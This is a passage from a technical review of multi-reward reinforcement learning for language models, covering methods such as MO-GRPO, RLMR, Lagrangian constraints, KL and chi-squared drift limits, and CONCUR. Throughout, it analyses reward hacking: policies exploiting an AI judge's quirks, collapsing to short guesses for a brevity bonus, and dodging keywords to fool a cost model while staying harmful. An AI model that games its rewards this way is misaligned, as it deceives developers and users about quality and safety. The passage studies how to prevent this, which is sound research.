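- SAW raised tool-calling accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points when added to GRPO or GDPO. The best configuration scored 36.6% with Qwen2.5-3B, which had scored 34.6% untrained. SAW added less than 3% to training time, whereas a rival method based on gradients added about 160% to 190%.
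- DRBO improved overall performance and balance in writing answers with citations and in conversations with online shoppers, according to Chen and colleagues.

DVAO's results are surprisingly good for a method so close to a plain sum. If they hold up, smaller steps on conflicting prompts may matter more than getting the weights right. SAW's gains are too small to settle much. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, correctness, the main task, stopped improving after about 30 steps, so SAW moved weight from it to format, even though a plateau doesn't mean that the model has mastered the task.

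### RLMR's penalty for breaking the rules

RLMR treats its two rewards differently. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, at Tencent, trained models for creative writing, where a request may set rules such as a maximum length. A reward model scores the quality of the writing and a second model checks whether the response follows every rule. RLMR subtracts a penalty from each response that breaks a rule, just large enough to put all of them below the group average by a margin γ:

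penalty = (n × v + n × γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k),

where n is the number of responses, k the number that break a rule, and v the highest score among those k. In their example, three responses score 8, 8 and 3 for quality, and the second breaks a rule. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3. The second response's advantage falls from +0.71 to −0.46, and the first one's rises from +0.71 to +1.39.

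A fixed weight can't guarantee this, because the penalty needed depends on how good the rule-breaking responses are. The formula has no solution when every response in a group breaks a rule, and RLMR discards such groups. In the two-reward model of GRPO, an easy reward causes harm in groups with no correct answer, so discarding those groups might be useful outside RLMR too.

Training Qwen2.5-32B on writing quality alone raised its WritingBench score from 6.14 to 7.05 but lowered its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 83.4% to 80.4%. An equal-weight average of the writing-quality reward and the reward for following rules gave 7.13 and 84.0%. RLMR did better than both, with 7.93 and 86.7%. On ComplexBench, which tests combined instructions, RLMR scored 79.0%, while a model trained only on the rules scored 83.9%.

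### How independently the studies measured the main task

The table compares how each study checked whether the main task was protected.

| Study | Measure of the main task | Comparison with training on the primary reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues, translation | An AI judge not used in training | One model, compared on BLEURT only |
| Ichihara and Jinnai, translation | An AI judge not used in training | One model, compared on BLEURT only |
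| Liu and colleagues | Benchmarks with known answers | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Benchmarks with known answers | Yes |
| He and colleagues, tool calling | Benchmark with known answers | No |
| He and colleagues, summaries | The AI judge that supplied the training rewards | No |
| Liao and colleagues | Other AI judges, rule checks and human experts | Yes |

SAW's result on summaries is the weakest of these. The total score rose from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, but the same model, with the same instructions, produced both the rewards and the final scores. If the policy learned to exploit a quirk of that judge, its final score would have risen too.

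### Balancing rewards and protecting the main one

MO-GRPO and the adaptive schemes *balance* the rewards, meaning that their formulas would work the same way if correctness and brevity swapped places. That suits the translation task, where the developers wanted both accuracy and readability and would accept a little less of one for enough of the other. Balancing doesn't *protect* a primary reward, which would require that no gain in the auxiliary reward could make up for failing at the main task. In the four-translation example, MO-GRPO removed most of the advantage of D, the worst translation, but still left it slightly positive.

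The difference shows up clearly in Li and colleagues' model of guessing and solving. Suppose that half of a large group guesses and half tries to solve the problem, that 90% of the attempts to solve it succeed, and that no response earns both rewards. Correctness then has an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.497, and brevity has 0.5 for both. Under MO-GRPO, a guess gets

−0.45 / 0.497 + 0.5 / 0.5 = +0.10,

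and an attempt to solve the problem gets −0.10 on average. Guessing comes out ahead for any success rate below 100% and any mix of the two. Both rewards have equal influence here, exactly as intended, and the policy still learns to guess, which fits MO-GRPO's collapse to nine-token answers with a brevity bonus.

Liu and colleagues tried to give correctness priority by lowering the weight of the length reward. With the 7B model, cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

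They then gated the length reward, giving it only for correct answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Only the last figure exceeds the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of GDPO's responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the untrained model's 85.6%. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect on length with the gate. Normalisation seems to work best when added to a rule that sets which reward takes priority.

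## Constraints with thresholds and limits on drift

A weighted sum encourages the model to keep increasing every reward, whatever weights the developer chooses. A constraint can remove that incentive once a reward reaches a chosen level, which is useful when the reward tracks quality only up to a point.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues applied this idea to language models trained with several rewards. Their experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use their method as a baseline.

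### Finding the point where a reward stops helping

GPT-2 read part of a conversation between two people and wrote the next line. Two rewards compared its line with the human-written one. METEOR, a score developed for machine translation, counts matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually add such scores with fixed weights to form a *composite reward*.

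Moskovitz and colleagues used an evaluation score that averaged six other automatic measures instead of human ratings. Three measured overlap with the original line, and three measured the variety and length of the wording. The researchers chose these measures because the score eventually fell when training pushed either reward too far, and they did not claim that it matched human preferences.

A *proxy point* is the value of a reward beyond which raising it further lowers the evaluation score. They located the proxy points in four steps:

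1. Train some copies of GPT-2 on METEOR alone and others on intent alone, ten runs in total, without a KL penalty.
2. Record both rewards and the evaluation score throughout each run.
3. Fit a smooth surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two rewards, leaving out regions with little data.
4. Take the highest point of the surface.

The resulting thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The surface is necessary because the two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. It peaked at different values from those the separate curves suggested, and the joint thresholds gave better results than the separate ones. However, the peak is a prediction, and none of the ten runs had reached it.

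### How multipliers hold a reward at its target

The best version of the method makes staying close to the original model the main objective and turns both rewards into constraints. Write v for a reward's current average and θ for its threshold. Training then solves

minimise KL(policy, original model) subject to v = θ for each reward.

The Lagrangian method replaces this with a single expression, in which each constraint has a multiplier μ:

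L = −KL + Σ μᵢ (vᵢ − θᵢ).

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multipliers to lower it. The basic update for a multiplier is

new μᵢ = μᵢ + η (θᵢ − vᵢ),

where η is a step size. A reward below its threshold gains weight and a reward above it loses weight. Because each constraint is an equality, a multiplier can go below zero, and the policy then earns more by lowering that reward. Moskovitz and colleagues kept each weight between −1 and 1 and combined the advantages as

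advantage = (N − Σ μᵢ) × closeness advantage + Σ μᵢ × advantage on reward i,

where N is the number of rewards and closeness means a low KL distance.

The table works through two updates with invented averages and a step size of 10.

| | METEOR average | METEOR weight | Intent average | Intent weight | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.2 | – | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| After update 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
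| After update 2 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.49 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

In the first update, METEOR is 0.03 below its threshold, so its weight rises by 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. Intent is 0.02 above its threshold, so its weight falls by 0.2 and becomes negative. Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 on each reward and −0.2 on closeness. Its combined advantage is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.32 = +0.08 after the first update and 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16 after the second, so training first makes the response more probable and then less probable.

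METEOR still has a positive weight after the second update, although it has already passed its threshold. A multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late, which can make training oscillate.

### The GPT-2 results

Moskovitz and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which DeepSeek derived GRPO, to compare several kinds of constraint with training on fixed reward weights. They ran each method five times, for 128,000 steps per run. They chose the best fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, and finding the proxy points also took ten runs.

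Holding each reward exactly at its threshold gave the best final evaluation score. Requiring each reward to reach at least its threshold scored slightly lower, possibly because the intent reward kept rising past 0.48. Maximising the weighted sum with the thresholds as upper limits did less well, apparently because training was unstable. Holding each reward at its threshold was also more stable than using fixed weights when training lasted three times as long.

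The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Lowering both by 10% made the evaluation score level off sooner, and raising both by 10% brought back the over-optimisation.

Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the thresholds within a single run, using Nelder–Mead, a search procedure that keeps a few candidate threshold pairs and repeatedly replaces the worst one. The method performed well and took 256,000 steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten preliminary runs of 128,000 steps each. They caution that few threshold pairs were achievable in this task, so the search may have started near a good one.

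The main weakness of these results is that the same evaluation score was used to set the thresholds and to judge the outcome. The comparison with fixed weights is fair, because the weights were tuned on the same score. It shows that multipliers can steer a policy to a known good point, but not that people would prefer the replies.

### An earlier constraint that protects the main task

A constraint can also protect the primary reward directly. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) does this for game-playing agents. In some games, agents rarely score by chance, so developers add an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In games where points are easy to find, the bonus distracts the agent, which then does worse than one trained on the game score alone.

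Their method maximises the score plus the bonus, subject to the condition that the agent's score equals the best score achievable without the bonus. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so they train a second policy on the game score alone and use its result as a moving threshold. If the agent with the bonus falls behind, a multiplier α rises, and the reward

(1 + α) × game score + exploration bonus

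puts more weight on the score. If it keeps up, α falls and the bonus matters more.

They reported consistent gains across 61 Atari games. This is relevant because the bonus is an auxiliary reward that is easy to earn, and success is measured by the game score. But the score in an Atari game is very nearly the true reward, so constraining it protects what the designers want far more strongly than constraining a reward model's score would.

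### Holding the proxy reward still while quality changes

In 2025, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested the version with exact targets on a larger model, Alpaca-7B, using one reward model instead of several hand-written scores. The preferences used to train that reward model came from a larger one, built on Llama3-8B, which served as a substitute for human judgement. To set the threshold, the researchers ran ordinary PPO several times, noted where the score from the larger reward model began to fall, and chose the most conservative value.

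The re-implementation also cut off multipliers at −1 and 1, instead of passing them through tanh as Moskovitz and colleagues had. Tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out as its output nears −1 or 1. On the flat part, a multiplier hardly changes in response to new violations. At a raw value of 2, tanh gives a weight of 0.96, which changes about 200 times more slowly than a weight near zero. In a short run, a reward could therefore keep a high weight long after reaching its threshold.

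The constraint then kept the smaller reward model's score near its threshold, as intended. But the larger model's score continued to change, and response length varied unpredictably, more than under any other method compared.

This is a serious problem for thresholds, because many different policies can earn the same average score, and some are much better than others. The study shows that a proxy reward can stay at its target while quality changes. It doesn't clearly show relocation, since it doesn't identify a new feature that the policy was exploiting. The instability may also come partly from the multipliers, and the researchers were promoting a rival method.

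### Multipliers inside GRPO

Lagrangian methods assume that a given multiplier, such as 0.5, means the same thing in every group of responses. GRPO's normalisation can break this assumption, and *Constrained GRPO* (Girgis et al., 2026) addresses this problem.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a constraint with a multiplier of 0.5 applies to responses that break some rule. Breaking the rule should then cost half as much as a correct answer earns. If the algorithm standardises correctness and rule-breaking separately, the actual cost depends on how widely each one varies:

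| Group of eight responses | Spread of correctness | Spread of rule-breaking | Cost of breaking the rule, in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, one breaks the rule | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| One correct, four break the rule | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The constraint is weakest on prompts where correct answers are rare and violations are common. Because this distortion varies from prompt to prompt, a multiplier cannot adjust to it as it could to a uniform one.

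Adding the terms before standardising keeps the penalty equal to half a correct answer in both groups. But GRPO then cancels the scaling from small multipliers, as it does with small weights. In groups where every response is correct, the penalty still has its full effect even when its multiplier has fallen almost to zero because the policy now meets the constraint. Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, avoids both problems.

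### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispense with changing multipliers. They train for helpfulness while a second model, the *cost model*, scores how harmful each response is. Training maximises

average helpfulness − λ × max(0, average cost − d),

where d is the highest acceptable average cost and λ is a fixed weight. The penalty is zero while the average cost stays below d.

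They prove that a large enough λ keeps the violation small. A policy that meets the constraint has no penalty, so the best policy under the formula must score at least as high as the best one that meets the constraint. Its penalty therefore can't exceed its extra helpfulness. If helpfulness lies between 0 and R, the violation is at most R/λ. With R = 10, a λ of 100 guarantees a violation of at most 0.1. The theorem as stated also allows helpfulness as low as −R, but the extra helpfulness could then be as large as 2R, so λ would have to be twice as large for the same guarantee.

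The proof assumes that training finds the best policy. Pandit and colleagues say that in practice they use a moderate λ without calculating R. The guarantee also covers only the average cost. If 95% of responses have a cost of 0.05 and 5% have a cost of 0.95, the average is 0.095, which satisfies a limit of 0.1 even though one response in twenty is probably harmful.

The paper's better evidence concerns the cost model. Safe RLHF, an earlier constrained method, learned its cost model partly from comparisons between pairs of responses. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless response into the unsafe range. That cost model also reacted to keywords. In one example, a user writing a novel asked how a character might pick a lock, and the reply was that it can't realistically be done without a lockpick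 and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The old cost model scored this reply 0.80 and classed it as unsafe, while the new one scored it 0.05.

A policy could satisfy a constraint on the old score by avoiding certain words while still giving harmful advice. The measured cost would be low, but the constraint would have relocated the reward hacking rather than removed it. The new cost model learned directly from labels and agreed with human judgements of safety about 92% of the time.

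Human evaluators preferred the new method's responses about 60% of the time, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is evidence about the true reward because people judged the responses. But the method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so either change could explain the preference.

### What the convergence proofs guarantee

A multiplier and a policy can chase each other without settling. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a simplified problem in which one number x stands for the policy and another, y, for the multiplier. In the one-dimensional case with a step size of 0.1, the updates are

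new x = x + 0.1y and new y = y − 0.1x.

The solution is x = y = 0. If the point starts at x = 1 and y = 0, each update rotates it around the solution and moves it about 0.5% further away. The distance grows from 1 to about 1.64 after 100 updates and to about 12 after 500.

Existing theory often guarantees only that the average over all updates approaches the solution. This is little help to a developer, who releases the final model rather than an average of every version. An *optimistic* update predicts the next change in the policy and multipliers and uses the prediction to correct the current step, which damps their rotation around the solution.

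They prove that the final policy then converges to the solution if training can choose any probabilities for the responses. The proof also requires the rewards to be bounded, the original model to give every response some probability, and at least one policy to satisfy the constraints by some margin. For a neural network, which can't represent every set of probabilities, they prove only that the final policy ends near the solution, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and the network's limitations.

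Human preference data adds uncertainty because the developer has to estimate the rewards from a limited number of comparisons. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) bounds how far this uncertainty can lead the resulting policy to violate a constraint. Its example maximises one group's satisfaction while guaranteeing another group a minimum. More comparisons tighten the bound, but only if the reward has the mathematical form that the method assumes. Otherwise, some error can remain however much data the developer collects.

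These proofs are about whether training satisfies the constraint as written. If the constraint uses a flawed score, perfect convergence only means the policy reliably meets the flawed requirement. Evidence that people are better off has to come from measurements like the human comparisons by Pandit and colleagues.

### KL penalties and extreme scores

A limit on drift is also a constraint, but on the distance from the original model instead of on a reward. Moskovitz and colleagues' PPO baseline, for example, sets a target KL distance of 0.5 and adjusts the penalty's coefficient much like a Lagrange multiplier.

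A developer can limit a policy's drift from the original model without knowing which feature the policy will exploit. If the original model behaves acceptably, a policy close to it should too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this reasoning fails when the proxy reward has heavy-tailed errors.

Suppose, for example, that the original model produces a worthless response with a score of R with probability 1/R³. A new policy produces it with probability 1/√R and otherwise behaves like the original.

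| Score of the worthless response | Its share in the original model | Its share in the new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 in 10¹² | 1% | 100 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.034 |
| 10⁸ | 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0045 |

Going down the table, the proxy reward rises while the KL distance shrinks. KL grows only with the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become, so a moderate KL penalty can't offset very high scores. This combination of rising reward and shrinking KL is impossible when the score distribution has light tails. If the probability of a score above R fell as e^(−R), raising the average from 1 to 101 would require a KL distance of at least 95.

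Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so this failure may be rare with current ones. GRPO offers some further protection, because a response in a group of eight cannot get an advantage above 2.65, however extreme its score.

Light tails don't make the KL penalty sufficient, though. The Alpaca-7B experiments tested several penalty strengths, and over-optimisation still occurred at fairly small distances. Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had more success combining a small KL penalty with several reward models. A response either needed good scores from all the models or lost points when they disagreed. They reported that this prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance. However, the Alpaca-7B study found that most of its baselines, including such ensembles,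 still over-optimised. This may be because reward models with similar training make the same mistakes on unfamiliar text.

### Other ways to measure drift

The KL penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of individual actions, so it can miss large changes in outcomes. A delivery robot that takes one wrong turn and then drives normally has changed its behaviour at a single junction but spends the rest of the day in the wrong district. An *occupancy measure* records how often a policy ends up in each situation and what it does there, so it would capture all the time spent in the wrong district.

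*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, recommends limiting the change in occupancy with a different distance, the chi-squared divergence (χ²). When a language model writes one response to one prompt, occupancy is just the probability of each response, so only the choice of distance matters. It matters a great deal when scores are extreme. The policy in the first row of the table has a KL distance of 0.22 but a χ² of about 100 million, because χ² squares the change in probability and divides the result by the original probability.

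The theory rests on the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward among the original model's responses. Measure each reward in standard deviations, and let a be the gain in proxy reward. The true reward then changes by at least

r × a − √((1 − r²)(χ² − a²)).

With r = 0.8 and a = 1, a policy with a χ² of 1.2 is sure to gain at least 0.53 in true reward. A policy with the same proxy gain but a χ² of 4 could lose as much as 0.24. Drift that doesn't raise the proxy reward is risky because the true reward may depend on whatever changed. Robust optimisation applies this reasoning by choosing the policy with the best worst case across all true rewards that fit the assumed correlation.

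Laidlaw and colleagues reported that χ² limits on occupancy reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty in four realistic settings, including training a language model on human preferences. The theory is attractive because it bounds the true reward. But a developer has to estimate r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, which requires measuring the true reward on a sample of responses.

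*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* instead limits how far the policy moves from the reward model's training data, rather than from the original policy. It trains the reward model to predict the next token in that data as well as to score responses. Tokens with a predicted probability below 0.01% count as unsupported, and training treats them as leading to a very bad outcome.

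This rule exists because reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar text. In three runs, the smaller reward model agreed with the larger one on 72% to 76% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when they contained unsupported ones (guessing would give 50%).

In another test, with GPT-4o as the judge, the method's responses beat the original model's 61.5% of the time after 158 steps, compared with 46.8% for ordinary PPO. GPT-4o had no part in the training reward, so this is reasonable evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. But the rule can't correct mistakes already in the training data. If the people who supplied the comparisons preferred long answers, long answers are familiar text, and the policy can still exploit that preference.

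### Who sets the threshold?

The main objection to constraints is that a threshold is itself a proxy. Someone has to decide that 0.48 is enough, which requires a measurement of quality that the developer lacks. Moskovitz and colleagues concede that all their methods need at least some access to the true objective, and a developer with that access could instead stop training when quality starts to fall.

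They answer that early stopping works badly with several rewards because each one stops being useful at a different point in training. Constraints can hold one reward in place while another still has room to improve. This is a good argument, but the Alpaca-7B result weakens it, since quality kept changing after the proxy reward had settled. A developer who uses thresholds would still need to keep measuring quality.

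They also suggest measuring quality only now and then, by pausing training to ask human evaluators or another AI model. The single-run search for thresholds works this way. It needs fewer measurements but turns them into a target, because the search keeps whichever thresholds score best. If an AI judge supplies the scores, the search could select thresholds that suit that judge's quirks, so the final check should use a different judge.

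Latham and Moharrami point out another problem with thresholds on a learned reward. People's comparisons reveal only differences between scores. If a reward model gives two responses 2.1 and 0.6, it predicts that people will prefer the first 82% of the time. Scores of 7.1 and 5.6 give the same prediction. A threshold of 4 would reject both responses in the first case and accept both in the second, although the human data can't distinguish them. Requiring a minimum improvement over the original model avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the improvement, but it doesn't help if the reward model is wrong about what counts as an improvement.

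The objection is weakest when the constrained reward is close to the true one, as in the Atari games. For a model trained on correctness and brevity, a developer could first train on correctness alone and measure accuracy, then maximise brevity while keeping accuracy within, say, one percentage point of that result. This constraint would still apply to average accuracy, so the whole drop could come from the hardest problems, where a short guess saves the most length. A separate minimum accuracy for hard problems would prevent that, provided training includes enough of them to measure it.

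## Length rewards that count only when the task succeeds

A gate applies to each response, while a constraint usually applies to an average. Gating the brevity reward prevented collapse in the brevity experiments, and Liu and colleagues found that it also kept the model from quickly optimizing for the length reward at the start of training. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) found that gated rewards can still hinder the main task when one model trains on several tasks at once, and they proposed a correction.

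### Four tasks and five gated rewards

The training prompts came in equal shares from four tasks, each with its own primary reward.

| Task | Primary reward | Gated auxiliary rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | Length |
| Programming | Share of tests passed | Length |
| Instruction following | Weighted share of criteria met, checked by a program | Length |
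| Writing | Weighted share of criteria met, checked by a judge model | Length, reward model's score |

*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate that makes auxiliary rewards, such as one for length, depend on the primary reward. A response with a primary reward of at least 0.5 keeps its auxiliary rewards in full. Below 0.5, no gated auxiliary reward can exceed the primary reward. Writing that meets 40% of its criteria can therefore earn at most 0.4 for length, and a wrong answer in mathematics earns no length reward.

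The length reward is 1 up to a reference length, usually the average length of the untrained model's successful responses to the same prompt. Beyond that it is

1 − (excess length / reference length)²,

so a response 10% over the reference earns 0.99, one 50% over earns 0.75, and one twice as long earns 0.

Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them. They repeated the run with all the gated rewards set to zero weight. This raised the mathematics score from 41.3 to 49.2 and the programming score by 1.8 points, but lowered the writing score from 62.3 to 57.0.

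Part of the loss in mathematics may simply result from shorter answers. The length reward keeps responses near the length the model used, before training, on problems it could already solve, while the benchmarks allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response. A developer might accept some loss of accuracy for shorter answers. But GDPO also gives length far more influence in some groups than one would expect from its weight.

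### Where the gate stops protecting the task

The gate withholds the auxiliary reward only from responses that fail. Among those that pass, that reward can still favour the worse response. For example, a story that meets 60% of its criteria and one that meets 95% both pass. If the weaker story is shorter, it can earn enough extra for length to outweigh its lower primary reward.

Leng and colleagues measured conflict between rewards as the share of an auxiliary reward's variation within a group that would have to be removed for it to stop contradicting the primary reward's ranking. On writing tasks, this share rose during training from 29% to 60% for the length reward and from 22% to 51% for the reward model's score. An auxiliary reward unrelated to the primary one would average about 75% in groups of eight. In mathematics, the share is always zero because the primary reward is either 0 or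 1 and the gate gives every wrong answer a length reward of 0.

Mathematics has a different problem, which arises when every response in a group is correct. The primary reward then can't distinguish the responses, so the length reward alone ranks them. Two groups of eight show how large the effect can be:

1. All eight responses are correct. Seven are within the reference length and one is 10% over, so the length rewards are 1 seven times and 0.99 once. The long response is 0.00875 below the average, and the standard deviation is 0.00354. Its score is −0.00875 / 0.00354 = −2.47.
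2. Four responses are correct and within the reference length, and four are wrong. Correctness and length both give 1 to the first four and 0 to the others. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.535, so a wrong response gets −0.935 from each reward, or −1.87 in total.

Training therefore discourages a correct answer that is slightly too long more strongly than it discourages a wrong answer in the second group. The score of −2.47 would be the same if the long response had lost 0.5 instead of 0.01. GDPO's later rescaling across the whole batch keeps the two scores in the same order, so it doesn't solve the problem. Towards the end of training, 16% of the mathematics groups used for updates contained only correct responses.

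GRPO causes the same problem because it cancels small weights. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, showed that when all responses in a group gave the same answer, GRPO ranked them only by an auxiliary reward that could change a response's total reward by at most 0.05.

### How CONCUR corrects the auxiliary scores

CONCUR changes the gated rewards' standardised scores before adding them to the primary reward's. This adjustment, called a *projection*, is the smallest change, measured by the sum of squared differences, that satisfies two rules. Under the *order rule*, a response with a higher primary reward cannot get a lower auxiliary score than one with a lower primary reward. Under the *ceiling rule*, responses with a perfect primary reward must all get the same auxiliary score.

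CONCUR first averages the auxiliary scores of all responses that have a perfect primary reward. It then goes through the responses from the lowest primary reward to the highest, and whenever the scores are in the wrong order, it replaces them with their average. The table shows the result for an invented group of four pieces of writing.

| Response | Primary reward | Length reward | Standardised length score | After the order rule only | After both rules |
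|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.2 | −1.32 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.44 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.0 | +1.02 | +1.02 | +0.44 |

A meets fewer criteria than B but is shorter. Under GDPO, adding the standardised primary scores gives totals of −0.87 for A and −1.58 for B, so training would favour A, the weaker response. After the correction, the totals are −1.74 for A and −0.70 for B, so it would favour B. C and D meet all the criteria, and their difference in length no longer matters under both rules.

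The default version, CONCUR-T, always applies both rules. The adaptive version, CONCUR-A, sometimes lifts the ceiling rule. For each task and auxiliary reward, it takes pairs of passing responses whose primary rewards differ and calculates how much more often the auxiliary reward ranks them in the same order as the primary reward than in the opposite order. If this difference is more than two standard errors above zero, CONCUR-A uses the auxiliary reward to rank the perfect responses too.

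This assumes that if an auxiliary reward agrees with the primary one among imperfect responses, it will also identify the best of the perfect ones. The experiments do not test that assumption. The rule also requires little agreement, because the standard error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. For programming on Qwen3-8B-Base, a net agreement of about 1% was enough to lift the ceiling rule at nearly every step, and the final programming score was 2.4 points lower than with CONCUR-T.

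In mathematics, neither version of CONCUR favors a short correct answer over a long correct one to the same problem. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the length reward only strengthens the existing preference for right ones, by a factor of at most two. If all the answers are right, it has no effect. This protects accuracy but leaves little incentive to make correct answers shorter.

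### Seven other methods on the same mixture

Leng and colleagues compared CONCUR with seven other ways of calculating advantages, including GRPO, GDPO and SAW. Of the other four, GD²PO discards responses when their rewards point in opposite directions, GEOMA combines rewards using a formula from welfare economics, MT-GRPO shifts weight towards tasks on which the model is doing worse, and PAPO applies auxiliary rewards only among passing responses. The table gives average scores over 15 benchmarks after 300 training steps.

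| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 41.5 | 44.1 |
| GRPO | 54.7 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| GDPO | 54.3 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| GD²PO | 54.1 | 57.4 | 55.7 |
| GEOMA | 53.8 | 56.7 | 52.9 |
| SAW | 54.2 | 58.0 | 54.4 |
| MT-GRPO | 53.1 | 57.2 | 56.7 |
| PAPO | 52.6 | 55.8 | 52.4 |
| GDPO without gated rewards | 56.7 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| CONCUR-T | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.1 |
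| CONCUR-A | 58.8 | 63.2 | 59.4 |

Both versions of CONCUR did best on all three models. All seven existing methods scored below the run that dropped the gated rewards. Six of the 15 benchmarks are in mathematics, where CONCUR gains most, so the averages favour it somewhat. Giving the four tasks equal weight reduces CONCUR-T's lead over GDPO to a still substantial 3.6, 4.6 and 5.0 points on the three models. But the table has one run per method on each model, and all runs used the same mixture of tasks.

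The next table separates the effects of the two rules. The last column gives the writing score from a second judge, which comes from a different model family and had no part in training.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | Programming | Writing | Writing, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GDPO | 41.3 | 59.0 | 62.3 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No gated rewards | 49.2 | 60.9 | 57.0 | 40.1 |
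| Qwen3-4B-Base | Order rule only | 42.2 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | CONCUR-T | 48.8 | 59.1 | 68.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GDPO | 46.6 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | No gated rewards | 55.5 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Order rule only | 47.4 | 62.5 | 73.8 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | CONCUR-T | 56.4 | 63.2 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GDPO | 50.2 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 46.8 |
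| OLMo-3-7B | No gated rewards | 59.4 | 62.4 | 49.9 | 39.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Order rule only | 49.0 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 49.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | CONCUR-T | 56.5 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

The order rule improved writing, and adding the ceiling rule improved mathematics by at least 6.6 points. The two-part diagnosis predicts this pattern. The order rule cannot change anything in mathematics, and the ceiling rule rarely applies to writing because few pieces get a perfect primary reward.

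With the second judge, the Qwen models still showed gains in writing, but smaller ones. On the 4B model, CONCUR-T's lead over GDPO shrank from 6.3 points to 2.2. On OLMo it shrank from 2.9 to 0.9, and five of the seven existing methods scored higher than either version of CONCUR. Some of the apparent improvement in writing was therefore probably specific to the training judge.

On OLMo, dropping the gated rewards also gave better results in mathematics and programming than either version of CONCUR. CONCUR-A scored 58.3 in mathematics, about a point lower, but only 60.2 in programming. A developer who wanted only those two skills from OLMo and didn't mind longer answers would do better without the length reward.

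Lower weights were not an adequate substitute for CONCUR. Halving the weight of every gated reward raised GDPO's mathematics scores by only 1.9, 0.8 and 2.6 points on the three models, while dropping those rewards raised them by 7.9, 8.9 and 9.2. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation had prevented collapse in Wang's household agents, but here it left mathematics more than six points below the run without gated rewards. Without the division, a slightly long answer loses less, but correct responses are still ranked by length.

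Leng and colleagues also tracked the auxiliary rewards that passing responses earned during training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the length reward rose in programming about as much under CONCUR as under GDPO. In mathematics, it fell below its starting level under CONCUR, though not as far as in the run without gated rewards. CONCUR recovered the accuracy in mathematics mostly by letting responses get longer.

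### Ranking correct answers by the quality of their reasoning

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a second reward to rank correct responses. They are concerned that a model learns less from a correctness reward as it improves, because more groups contain only correct answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%.

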